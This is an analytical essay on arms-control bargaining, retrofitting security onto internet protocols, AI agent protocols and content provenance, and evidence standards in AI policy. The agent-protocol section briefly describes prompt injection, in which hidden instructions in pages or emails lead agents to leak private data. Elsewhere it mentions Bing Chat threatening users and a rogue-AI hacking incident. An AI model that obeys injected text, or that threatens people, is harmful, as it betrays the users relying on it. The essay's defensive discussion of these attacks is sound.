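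Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

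This case suggests that a large gap in power can make monitoring harder, because the weaker state has more to fear from what inspectors find. Soviet leaders had a similar worry during the Cold War. Nikita Khrushchev told an American diplomat that inspectors would be unable to resist spying.

### What unequal states have signed

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, states with unequal navies agreed to keep them unequal. The treaty set the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan had wanted a larger share, but the United States could easily have outbuilt it, so without a treaty the gap would probably have grown. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had read Japan's telegrams and knew how far Japan would give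 way.

The prospect of a growing gap therefore seems to have made the weaker side more willing to sign. The stronger side wanted to save money and doubted that Congress would pay for all the ships it had planned. Coe and Vaynman add that battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspections. The same governments could not agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. The ratio lasted over a decade, until Japan, which had the smaller share, decided it could do better alone. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

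The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is even more unequal. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred its other members from having them. In return, those members got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would negotiate about disarmament. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or more countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

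The treaty seems to support the dominant-state theory only in part, because two rivals had to dominate together. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They contrast the treaty with the American plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The treaty shows that two leading powers can limit what weaker countries do, but it is much weaker evidence that one of them can get the other to accept second place.

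The strategic arms talks fit the idea that rivals need to be roughly equal to reach an agreement. The Soviets signed limits on missile launchers in 1972, after they had caught up in numbers. But spy satellites had also improved during the 1960s, and Coe and Vaynman credit them with making a deal possible without inspections. Because both changes came in the same decade, this case can't separate the two explanations. According to Fearon, monitoring was not the main obstacle by then, and the talks dragged on because the two sides disagreed about which weapons to count and how many each could have.

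States agreed to two bans before they had much to give up. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon more than two years before anyone landed there. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. China had offered such a laser for sale that year, and the American military had been developing its own, but no army depended on these weapons.

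Both cases fit Young's theory, but a simpler explanation is that states may have agreed early because the weapons weren't worth much to them. Ground-based missiles could already deliver nuclear warheads more cheaply and accurately than satellites could, and armies had other ways to disable enemy soldiers. The treaty still let ordinary missiles pass through space, and the protocol still allowed lasers for aiming and measuring distances. The bans are therefore a poor guide to limits on frontier AI, which both the United States and China consider extremely valuable.

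### The United States and China in late 2026

Whether the American lead is growing depends on the measure. By the estimates above, the best open models, most of them Chinese, are months behind the best closed ones, and the gap shows no clear trend. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap may be larger. The forecast quoted earlier predicts that the American lead over Huawei in chips will grow quickly. If Congress bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, the gap in computing power could widen faster.

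Automated research could widen the gap in models as well. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind and keeps improving at its old pace, while an American one moves twice as fast, as METR estimates Anthropic now does. After a year, the gap would equal 18 months of progress at the old pace. The real gap would probably grow less, because Chinese developers also use AI in their research and can learn from American models. Still, a government that took this calculation seriously would expect a large, rapid shift in power, which is the condition for a commitment problem.

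The two governments have agreed on very little. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As with the laser protocol, the governments gave up something that neither military was known to want. Neither government could easily check the other's compliance.

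Other countries have tried to go further. Six of them, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). By Fearon's reasoning, his deadline will probably do little by itself, since no government loses anything if the year ends without a framework.

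Fearon's account of hard bargaining seems to fit this situation best. If American leaders expect their advantage in chips to grow, they have the same reason to hold out as Dulles did. Chinese leaders might also hold out if they expect their own chipmakers to catch up. The veil of uncertainty explains less, because both sides know who leads now. But neither knows whether it could control a much more capable system, and that uncertainty may still help them agree on rules about the danger, such as sharing warnings when a model escapes its developer's control.

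The size of the power gap seems to matter less than how each side expects it to change. An agreement to divide the benefits of AI would depend on the winner's goodwill, while one to limit training would depend mainly on monitoring. Large data centres, like battleships, take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so the two governments could probably count them. It is harder to see what the chips inside are doing, and the chips, like aircraft, have both civilian and military uses. Barnett adds that states may keep some chips at secret military sites, and that even an honest state would have to convince its rivals that it had no undeclared chips.

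States that wait might still reach a deal. Once a shift in power is over, the commitment problem eases, and the weaker side may accept terms it would have rejected before. But the leader would largely set those terms, and the agreement would come too late to prevent any disaster that happened during the race.

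## Can security be added later to internet protocols and AI agent systems?

Adding security to a shared protocol can fail even when nobody objects, because thousands of organisations have to make the change and each can leave it to the others. Engineers have spent about thirty years adding protections that the internet's early protocols lacked. AI agents are now getting shared protocols too.

### What the internet's designers left out

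David Clark, a computer scientist who helped design the internet's core protocols, lists the designers' seven goals in order of importance in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The first was for the network to keep working when parts of it failed. The next five were to carry several types of traffic, join many kinds of network, let separate organisations manage their own parts, be cost-effective and let new computers connect easily. The last was to account for the resources people used. The American military funded the work, and in wartime it would care more about getting messages through than about tracking who used which line. Clark thought a commercial network would have put accounting near the top and survival near the bottom.

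In a commentary he added in 2013, Clark noted that the word "security" does not appear in the list, and that nothing in the discussion of failures suggests someone might cause them on purpose. He found this odd, since security had become an important objective by the early 1990s. When he drew up requirements for a new internet around 2008, he put security first.

The fourth goal made the omission hard to repair. Separate organisations run the internet's parts, so nobody can order them all to upgrade.

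*From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) describes email as having an architecture from the 1980s with little built-in security. The sender fills in the "From" address that the reader sees, so a thief can write to a bank's customers from what looks like the bank's own address.

Routing had the same weakness. The internet's tens of thousands of networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach, and BGP has no built-in way to check them. In February 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it, but the announcement spread abroad and cut off much of the world from YouTube for about two hours.

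The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. Its answers originally carried no signature, so a computer could not reliably tell a genuine answer from a forged one that sent the user to a criminal's site.

### Decades of repairs

Each of these protocols later got a retrofit, a safeguard added after the system was in wide use. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let a domain's owner sign its records so that servers looking up names can check them.

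For routing, engineers developed the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which became a standard in 2012, according to *RPKI* (2024). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement naming the network that may announce those addresses. Other networks can then reject announcements that don't match, a check called route-origin validation.

Email needed several additions to verify senders. One lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, and another adds a digital signature. A third, DMARC, checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches the one verified by those methods. It also lets the owner tell receivers whether to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

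Engineers created IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, because the old version, IPv4, had too few addresses for the growing internet. IPv6 is a useful comparison because its main purpose is not security.

The adoption figures below come from APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026), Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) and Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (2026).

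| Upgrade | Start date | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | 1997, redesigned in 2005 | 7% of domains signed; 36% of lookups checked (2025) |
| IPv6 | 1998 | 50% of Google's users (March 2026) |
| RPKI | 2012 | 67% of announced address blocks signed (July 2026) |
| DMARC | 2012 | 58% of leading domains have a policy; 37% enforce one (August 2026) |

Chenard heads a company that works on email security, but the policies are public and anyone can count them.

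A signature protects nobody until someone checks it. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36 per cent did no route-origin validation and only 12 per cent had full protection. The retrofit is stronger than it looks from the 12 per cent figure. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* finds that route announcements that fail validation rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many of the largest networks reject them.

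Even full adoption of origin checks would leave gaps. In August 2022 an attacker announced some of Amazon's addresses and passed the check by listing Amazon's own network number as the origin. For about two and a half hours the attacker could send users of a cryptocurrency service to a fake website, and stole roughly $235,000, according to Ipregistry. A newer kind of record, in which each network lists its providers, would catch many such forgeries. The regional registries began accepting these records in December 2025, and 2.5 per cent of networks had published one by late July.

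### Why each organisation waits for the others

Several secure versions of BGP existed by 2006, when *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) studied what would make internet providers adopt one. The basic reason for the delay, according to Servillo and colleagues, is that each network pays its own costs while the benefits are shared.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can stop a good safeguard. Suppose adoption costs each network 10 and brings a benefit that grows in proportion to the share of other networks that have adopted, reaching 25 when all of them have. Adopting is then worthwhile only once more than 40 per cent of the others have done so. Every network would be 15 better off if they all adopted, but none has a reason to go first.

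The threshold is higher if a safeguard works only when everyone along the path has adopted it. BGPsec, a 2017 standard that remains essentially undeployed, signs each step of a route, but any network on the path that hasn't adopted it strips the signatures out. If a typical route crosses three other networks and half of all networks have adopted BGPsec, only one route in eight gets any protection. With the same costs and benefits, joining is worthwhile only once 74 per cent of networks have done so.

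Real networks differ, and a few adopt early because their costs are low or their customers demand it. But early adopters also run risks that the example leaves out. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that networks sign their own routes before they check other people's, partly because a network that checks may drop legitimate traffic. Signing can go wrong too, as when a mistake while signing North Korea's four blocks of addresses cut off the country's tiny internet.

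DNSSEC carries a similar risk, since a badly timed key change can make a domain unreachable. Expertise alone doesn't seem to ensure adoption. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* (2026) reports on a check of 905 domains in twelve sectors. About 34 per cent of the government domains used DNSSEC, compared with 20 per cent for the largest cloud companies and 3 per cent for sports brands. The article attributes the differences to habit, because someone has to keep maintaining the keys after setup. The sample was small and not random, but it's hard to believe the cloud companies lacked the expertise.

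Networks that adopt IPv6 early usually have to support IPv4 as well, to reach everyone who hasn't switched. The world was running out of IPv4 addresses, which gave networks a strong reason to switch, but IPv6 still took 28 years to reach half of Google's users. Ford puts average IPv6 adoption across several sources at 43 per cent, with France at 73 per cent and Spain at 10 per cent.

A central authority can shorten the wait. Between April and July 2026, China's national registry published signed statements for the country's main internet providers, and coverage of Chinese routes rose from 4 to 81 per cent. These figures cover only signing, and few countries have an authority that can do so much for their networks.

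### How encrypted web traffic spread

HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, also spread slowly at first after the browser company Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that twenty years later it accounted for only 30 to 45 per cent of pages loaded in Google's Chrome browser. By about 2020 the share was between 95 and 99 per cent. Let's Encrypt's *10 years* (2025) reports a smaller rise in Firefox, from below 30 per cent to about 80 per cent worldwide. The two browsers have different users, but in both, most of the rise took about five years.

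One cause was the cost of getting a certificate, which a website needs to prove its identity. Site owners used to buy certificates and install them by hand. In September 2015 the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing them free through automatic software. In the example above, cutting the cost from 10 to 2 lowers the threshold from 40 to 8 per cent.

Large platforms then chose encryption for their customers. Let's Encrypt began issuing more than a million certificates a day in September 2018, after the website builders Squarespace and Shopify connected their systems to it. Many shop owners got encryption without having to know what a certificate was. Browsers added pressure by marking unencrypted pages as "Not secure".

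HTTPS also helped its first adopters immediately. Every major browser already supported it, so a shop that adopted it protected its own customers even if other shops did not. BGPsec helps only when nearly everyone adopts it, and making it cheaper would not change that. The HTTPS case therefore shows how to speed up a retrofit that helps early adopters, but it is weaker evidence about one that depends on near-universal adoption.

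Browsers still have to deal with the sites that never switched to encryption. In October 2025, Chrome's developers planned to make the browser ask permission before a user's first visit to an unencrypted public site, starting a year later. In their trial, the typical user saw fewer than one warning a week. Users would not have tolerated such a warning in 2015, when more than half of pages would have triggered it.

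Supporters of DNSSEC want to copy this success by automating the exchange of keys. Several national registries, including those for Switzerland and Sweden, already do so. Domains ending in .com, which make up 42 per cent of all domains, can't use the method until ICANN, the body that oversees such names, approves it.

Email falls between HTTPS and DNSSEC. Fewer than 5 per cent of domains used DMARC before 2019. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to their users would need it, and Microsoft followed in 2025. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 per cent after the new rules. But senders can meet the DMARC requirement with a policy that requests no action against forged messages, and more than a third of the leading domains with DMARC still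 have such a policy.

### Whether early security would have kept the internet small

Someone could reply that Clark and his colleagues were right to leave security until later. One of their goals was to make new computers easy to connect. Strict checks would have made that harder, and a secure network that few people joined would have been of little use. Encryption was also slow on the computers of the time, and American export controls would have made it hard to share abroad.

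Some evidence suggests that a protocol can win adoption before it has strong security. X.400, a rival email standard, gained security features in 1988 and lost to the internet's simpler system, though mainly because X.400 was complicated and expensive to run. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) distinguishes the factors that get a protocol adopted at first from those that make it wildly successful, and places adequate protection against threats among the latter. Servillo and colleagues similarly conclude that routing designs that networks could adopt gradually have consistently beaten designs with stronger guarantees.

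The objection is persuasive against compulsory security in 1980, but there were less demanding choices. Thaler and Aboba observe that a protocol with security flaws can still succeed if its design leaves room to fix them. Early email could have reserved a place for a signature and told receivers what to do if it was missing, without making anyone sign. That small effort would have kept open the option of adding signatures later. The incentive to wait would have remained, but later engineers would have been spared some of the work of fitting signatures around software that wasn't designed for them.

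### Protocols for AI agents

In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared way to connect AI applications to tools such as calendars, databases and code repositories. A company that builds one MCP server for its product can offer it to every AI application that supports the protocol. The first version had no standard way for a remote server to check who was connecting and what the user had allowed. Many early servers ran on the user's own computer, where these checks mattered less.

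A March 2025 revision of MCP added authorisation using OAuth, an existing standard that lets one service use a person's account on another without learning the password. A June revision made it harder for a malicious server to reuse a credential meant for another server. The first fix came four months after MCP's release, while the first version of DNSSEC came fourteen years after DNS. But authorisation is still optional in MCP, and security researchers have found servers on the public internet that anyone can access.

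In April 2025, Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol for agents that work with other agents. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its abilities and the credentials it requires. The design included login methods from the start. A later version let developers sign the cards, but signatures are optional, so a stranger may not know who wrote a card.

Many known incidents have a different cause. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads the text follows them. Researchers have shown that a message planted in a public software project could lead an agent to reveal the contents of a private project. In another case, an email tool worked normally until an update made it copy users' messages to an outside address.

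Better logins would not stop either attack, because the agent's credentials are genuine and the user chose the tool. Similarly, the Amazon forgery passed the routing check because the check covered something the attacker did not need to break. To resist prompt injection, either the model has to distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads, or its developer has to limit what it can do after reading untrusted text. A new version of MCP could help with those limits, but it can't make the model reliably tell instructions from other text.

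### Identities for agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues argue that agents will need shared systems outside the models, much as online commerce needed HTTPS. They propose identifiers for individual agents, certificates describing how an agent behaves, and ways to link an agent to a person or company that is accountable for it. They also propose channels for reporting incidents and ways to undo an agent's actions. A shop that received a fraudulent order from an agent could then find out who was responsible and perhaps cancel the transaction.

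Identifiers for AI agents face the same problem as signed routes. While few agents have them, shops gain little by asking for them, so developers have little reason to add them. An identifier that follows an agent everywhere could also let companies track what its owner buys and reads. Linking the agent to a person only when something goes wrong would reduce that risk, but someone trustworthy would have to hold the records of who owns each agent.

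American standards bodies began work on agent security fairly early. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, and the next month it launched an initiative on agent standards. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also proposed a project to test how existing identity and login standards could work for agents. Companies can ignore the guidance these efforts produce unless a regulator or a large customer requires it.

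AI agents differ most from the early internet in who controls the software. A few companies make the applications that most people use to access agents, and these companies can update them overnight, as chip owners can update some firmware. If the largest of these companies blocked connections to remote servers that lack authorisation, the servers' owners would have to add it or lose most of their users. Google and Yahoo used the same kind of power over email senders. The option to add basic authentication for agents therefore looks likely to last for some years.

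That power has limits, because companies also build their own agents from open-weight models and connect them to private servers, which no outside platform can update. Chrome's figures suggest that such private systems may be slower to adopt security measures. On Linux, HTTPS accounts for 84 per cent of page visits, but for nearly 97 per cent once private sites such as company intranets are excluded. A dominant platform could also write identity rules that exclude its competitors' agents.

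Platforms could require narrow permissions for agents now. Permissions will be harder to tighten once businesses have built services that depend on an agent having full access to a user's account.

### Marking what AI makes

Images and recordings are harder to protect than agent connections, because people copy them from one service to another. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a standard for content credentials. A credential is attached to a file and contains a signed record of the file's origin and edits. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches.

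The record is easy to remove, however, and a screenshot doesn't include it. Länge and colleagues describe the same problem with signed email, where the receiver of an unsigned message can't tell whether the sender is dishonest or just doesn't use signatures. As long as most honest photographs have no credential, a missing one means very little.

Watermarking hides a signal in the content itself, for instance by slightly changing an image's pixels or a model's choice of words. Google said in May 2025 that it had marked more than 10 billion items with its SynthID system. A watermark can survive cropping or compression that would remove a credential, but people need the right detector to find it. Someone who runs an open-weight image generator can often switch the watermark off.

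As with routing, signing is further along than checking. Some cameras and phones, including Google's Pixel 10, now attach content credentials to pictures, but the services where people see pictures have done less to check them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a content credential to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

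The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027, but negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 on 2 December 2026. The duty does not apply to platforms that display the output, but a 2025 California law requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find, starting in January 2027.

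Platforms can start displaying credentials at any time, so that option does not expire soon. A camera, however, has to create the credential when it takes the picture. If a photograph taken this year has no credential, signing it later can show that it existed by then, but not that a camera took it.

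## Telling a real deadline from a false alarm, and a reason to wait from an excuse

We can easily show that a camera can't sign a photograph it took last year, but most deadlines in the AI debate are much harder to check. Supporters of a rule can claim that time is running out, and opponents can ask for more evidence first. Either side may be right, and either may be using its argument as a tactic.

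### How evidence becomes skewed

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that policy needs evidence. They object to setting the standard of proof so high that governments neglect some dangers altogether, because researchers and companies produce far more evidence about some dangers than about others.

Companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so other developers could not learn from them.

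Some effects are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model's insults about an ethnic group, and developers can train the model to stop, but it may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms. There is no data on a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

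AI research also has financial ties to industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and his co-authors also cite research in which most of the computer science professors studied had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

These pressures can make AI look dangerous as well as safe. A company can advertise a model by stressing the harm it could do, as some researchers accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2.

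### Tobacco, fossil fuels and a letter about AI

Casper and colleagues present three quotations with the topics removed and ask readers to guess which is about AI. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI bill in a letter, saying that current evidence did not justify its precautions.

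The resemblance, though striking, is weak evidence that the three cases are alike. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was asking Congress to wait for evidence it already had. Oil companies had internal reports predicting severe harm from climate change. Lofgren's letter said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties, and in 2024 that was true. A request for more evidence is much more suspicious when the evidence already exists, especially if the people making the request are hiding it.

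S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign of delay and later regretted it. He wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because some people who ask for evidence then collect it.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a mandatory nutrition label is a process rule. Not knowing enough about an ingredient can be a good reason to postpone banning it, but it is a reason to require the label now.

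They propose 15 objectives of the second kind. Governments would set up AI institutes and make developers register their frontier models. Developers would have to document:

- each model's basic features and intended uses
- their own risk assessments and those of independent outsiders
- their plans for reducing risks and for monitoring models after release
- their security, computing power and shutdown procedures

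The public would see an edited version of these documents, and courts could compare a developer's practices with those of its competitors. The remaining objectives are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents promptly.

By the paper's count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the 15 objectives and partly met five. The United States met one, because it had an AI institute. The state laws described earlier have since met several of the others.

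The documents matter because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. Requiring companies to record their risk assessments makes it harder for them to stay ignorant of the dangers.

The paper calls the cost of a mistaken registration requirement "practically negligible", which is probably right. But other process rules can be expensive, like the constantly revised reports in the Texas bill that Rinehart criticised. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, which is a good answer for OpenAI but not for a small company.

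### The reply from the other side

The paper's targets include 17 researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who published a call for evidence-based AI policy in 2024. Five of them had company ties that their article did not disclose. They asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, but that is not very different from postponing substantive rules.

All 17 wrote about the subject again in *Science* in July 2025, with three new co-authors and a list of company ties. They cited the criticism and agreed that people had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, giving tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. They argued that governments should use policy to produce evidence faster. Their proposals included testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, a system for reporting harm, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models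 in good faith.

The two groups now agree on most of what governments should do first and differ more in emphasis. The *Science* paper recommends encouraging developers to work with outside testers, while Casper and his co-authors say governments can require it. The investor Martin Casado is more resistant to new rules, arguing that governments should keep to existing ones until they understand AI's marginal risks. He identifies the missing evidence, but his argument would be more convincing with a plan for getting it.

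### What happened after California's veto

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the bill that Lofgren opposed. Besides the shutdown requirement, it would have made developers give their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats from models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

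Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that no "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI had informed it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it was "patently absurd" to suggest that it lacked an empirical basis.

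Newsom did at least say who would collect the evidence. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he was working on the analysis with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers. In his veto message, he set no deadline and didn't say which findings would persuade him to sign a similar bill.

The group drafted its report in March 2025 and revised it after public comments, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. They counted historical cases and simulations as evidence, so a government need not wait for a disaster, and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener then expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow their advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency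 Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

This was quick for legislation, which is good evidence that Newsom's request was more than an excuse. But the new law was weaker, because its supporters gave up safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. SB 53 also has a computing threshold, although Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for a similar one. Casper and his co-authors point out that a crude threshold does less harm in a law that mainly requires disclosure, but the objection evidently mattered less to Newsom than his message had suggested.

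In September 2026, Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered an incident involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. Nine days later, Newsom issued his executive order on shutdown powers and outside checks. The call for evidence had led to real action on disclosure, but two years after the veto the governor was still taking advice on one of the bill's main safeguards.

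### The missile gap

Acting on a false alarm can do as much damage as waiting without good reason. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans began to fear that it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The agencies expected the Soviet Union's best opportunity to exploit its lead to come in mid-1961, before the United States finished protecting its own forces.

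By February 1960 the estimate for mid-1961 had fallen to between 140 and 200 launchers. The agencies disagreed widely. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that the Army and Navy had forecast 50 the previous year, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. In September 1961, with much better information, the agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25 in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which was still slightly too high. The Soviets had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, and the United States never had fewer than they did during the supposed gap, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

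Part of the mistake was an unfair comparison. Until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress estimates of how many missiles the Soviets could build, not how many they probably would. Politicians compared those figures with the number the United States planned to build.

The analysts had also decided that a lack of firm evidence of Soviet missile sites did not mean there were none. This was reasonable while they could see very little of the country, but less so as they searched more of it. If ten launch complexes had been scattered at random across the likely territory and analysts had examined half of it, the chance of missing all ten would have been about one in a thousand. In April 1960 a new working group found only one operational site, according to a history published by the Department of Defense, but the official estimate hardly changed before that November's presidential election.

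Several people gained from the alarm. The Air Force wanted money for missiles and bombers, and Senator John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap in his campaign for president. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" to convince Americans of Soviet power. But a motive doesn't prove someone wrong. The Army and Navy, which gave the lowest forecasts, also had a motive, because they were competing with the Air Force for money. Better intelligence, including photographs from the first spy satellites, eventually settled the dispute.

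### The window of vulnerability

A similar alarm spread in the late 1970s, after the Soviets put several warheads on each of their largest missiles. Many American officials and experts believed that a Soviet first strike could soon destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles. They used the term "window of vulnerability" for the years before new American missiles could restore the balance.

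Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked these fears against records kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet official. The table compares several American estimates from both alarms with later figures.

| | American estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 | 10–25 (still slightly too high) |
| Typical miss distance of improved Soviet missiles, late 1970s | 220–280 metres | 350–400 metres |
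| Pressure that the strongest Soviet silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch or more | 1,500 pounds per square inch |
| Soviet ICBM warheads, 1988 | About 10,000 | 6,200–6,500 planned |

The error in estimating accuracy mattered most. For a warhead of a given size, the ability to destroy a hardened silo falls roughly with the square of the miss distance. An analyst who assumed a miss distance of 250 metres when the true figure was 375 would rate each warhead more than twice as effective as it was. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviets had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited them with ten years earlier.

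He also found that Soviet planners put most of their effort into missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate. They considered guided warheads, which would have been far more accurate, but did not deploy them on the missiles of that period. Most of his figures come from one man's papers, which is a weakness. However, the test flights behind the accuracy figures were shorter than a flight to the United States, so the missiles would probably have been even less accurate in a war.

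This result complicates the history of the failed MIRV ban. American officials warned in 1969 that multiple warheads would endanger their silos by 1978. That danger came much later than they expected, but they were right that a ban would become much harder to verify once testing ended. A deadline can therefore be real even when people exaggerate the danger behind it. In the illustrative model, the deadline affects *s*, the chance that the option survives, while the danger is measured by the size and likelihood of the harm, so evidence about one does not settle the other.

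### Why belief in a closing window is dangerous

The political scientist Van Evera argues in *Military Power and the Causes of War* that military windows of this kind are "common in perception, rare in reality". A government that expects to become weaker may be tempted to fight early, as in Fearon's theory. It may also cut negotiations short, as Van Evera says the Soviet Union did with Finland in 1939, which leaves the two sides no time to reach a deal or learn how determined the other is. He quotes the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who called preventive war "suicide from fear of death".

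The belief that conquest is easy is enough to cause these dangers. Van Evera (1998) explains in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that governments that hold this belief will act as if it were true. They then see small changes in military strength as serious threats and find arguments for attacking early more persuasive.

A hurried response can also alarm the other side. In interviews described in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former Soviet officials recalled that American missile silos had looked poorly protected and close together, so Soviet commanders concluded that the United States meant to fire the missiles first. Each country had taken the other's forces as a sign of a planned attack.

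Van Evera's claim that real windows are rare is a judgement about military power, and it doesn't apply directly to every AI decision. For example, published model weights can't be recalled, and we can know that without judging a rival's strength. His warning applies most clearly to claims that one country must win an AI race, or stop a rival from winning, within a year or two.

### Two sets of questions

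These cases suggest different questions for people who want to wait and people who want to hurry.

| For a call to wait | For a call to hurry |
|---|---|
| Which evidence would change the decision? | What will close the window? |
| Who is gathering it? | By when? |
| When will it arrive? | How could anyone see it closing? |
| Will the option still exist then? | Who gains from haste? |

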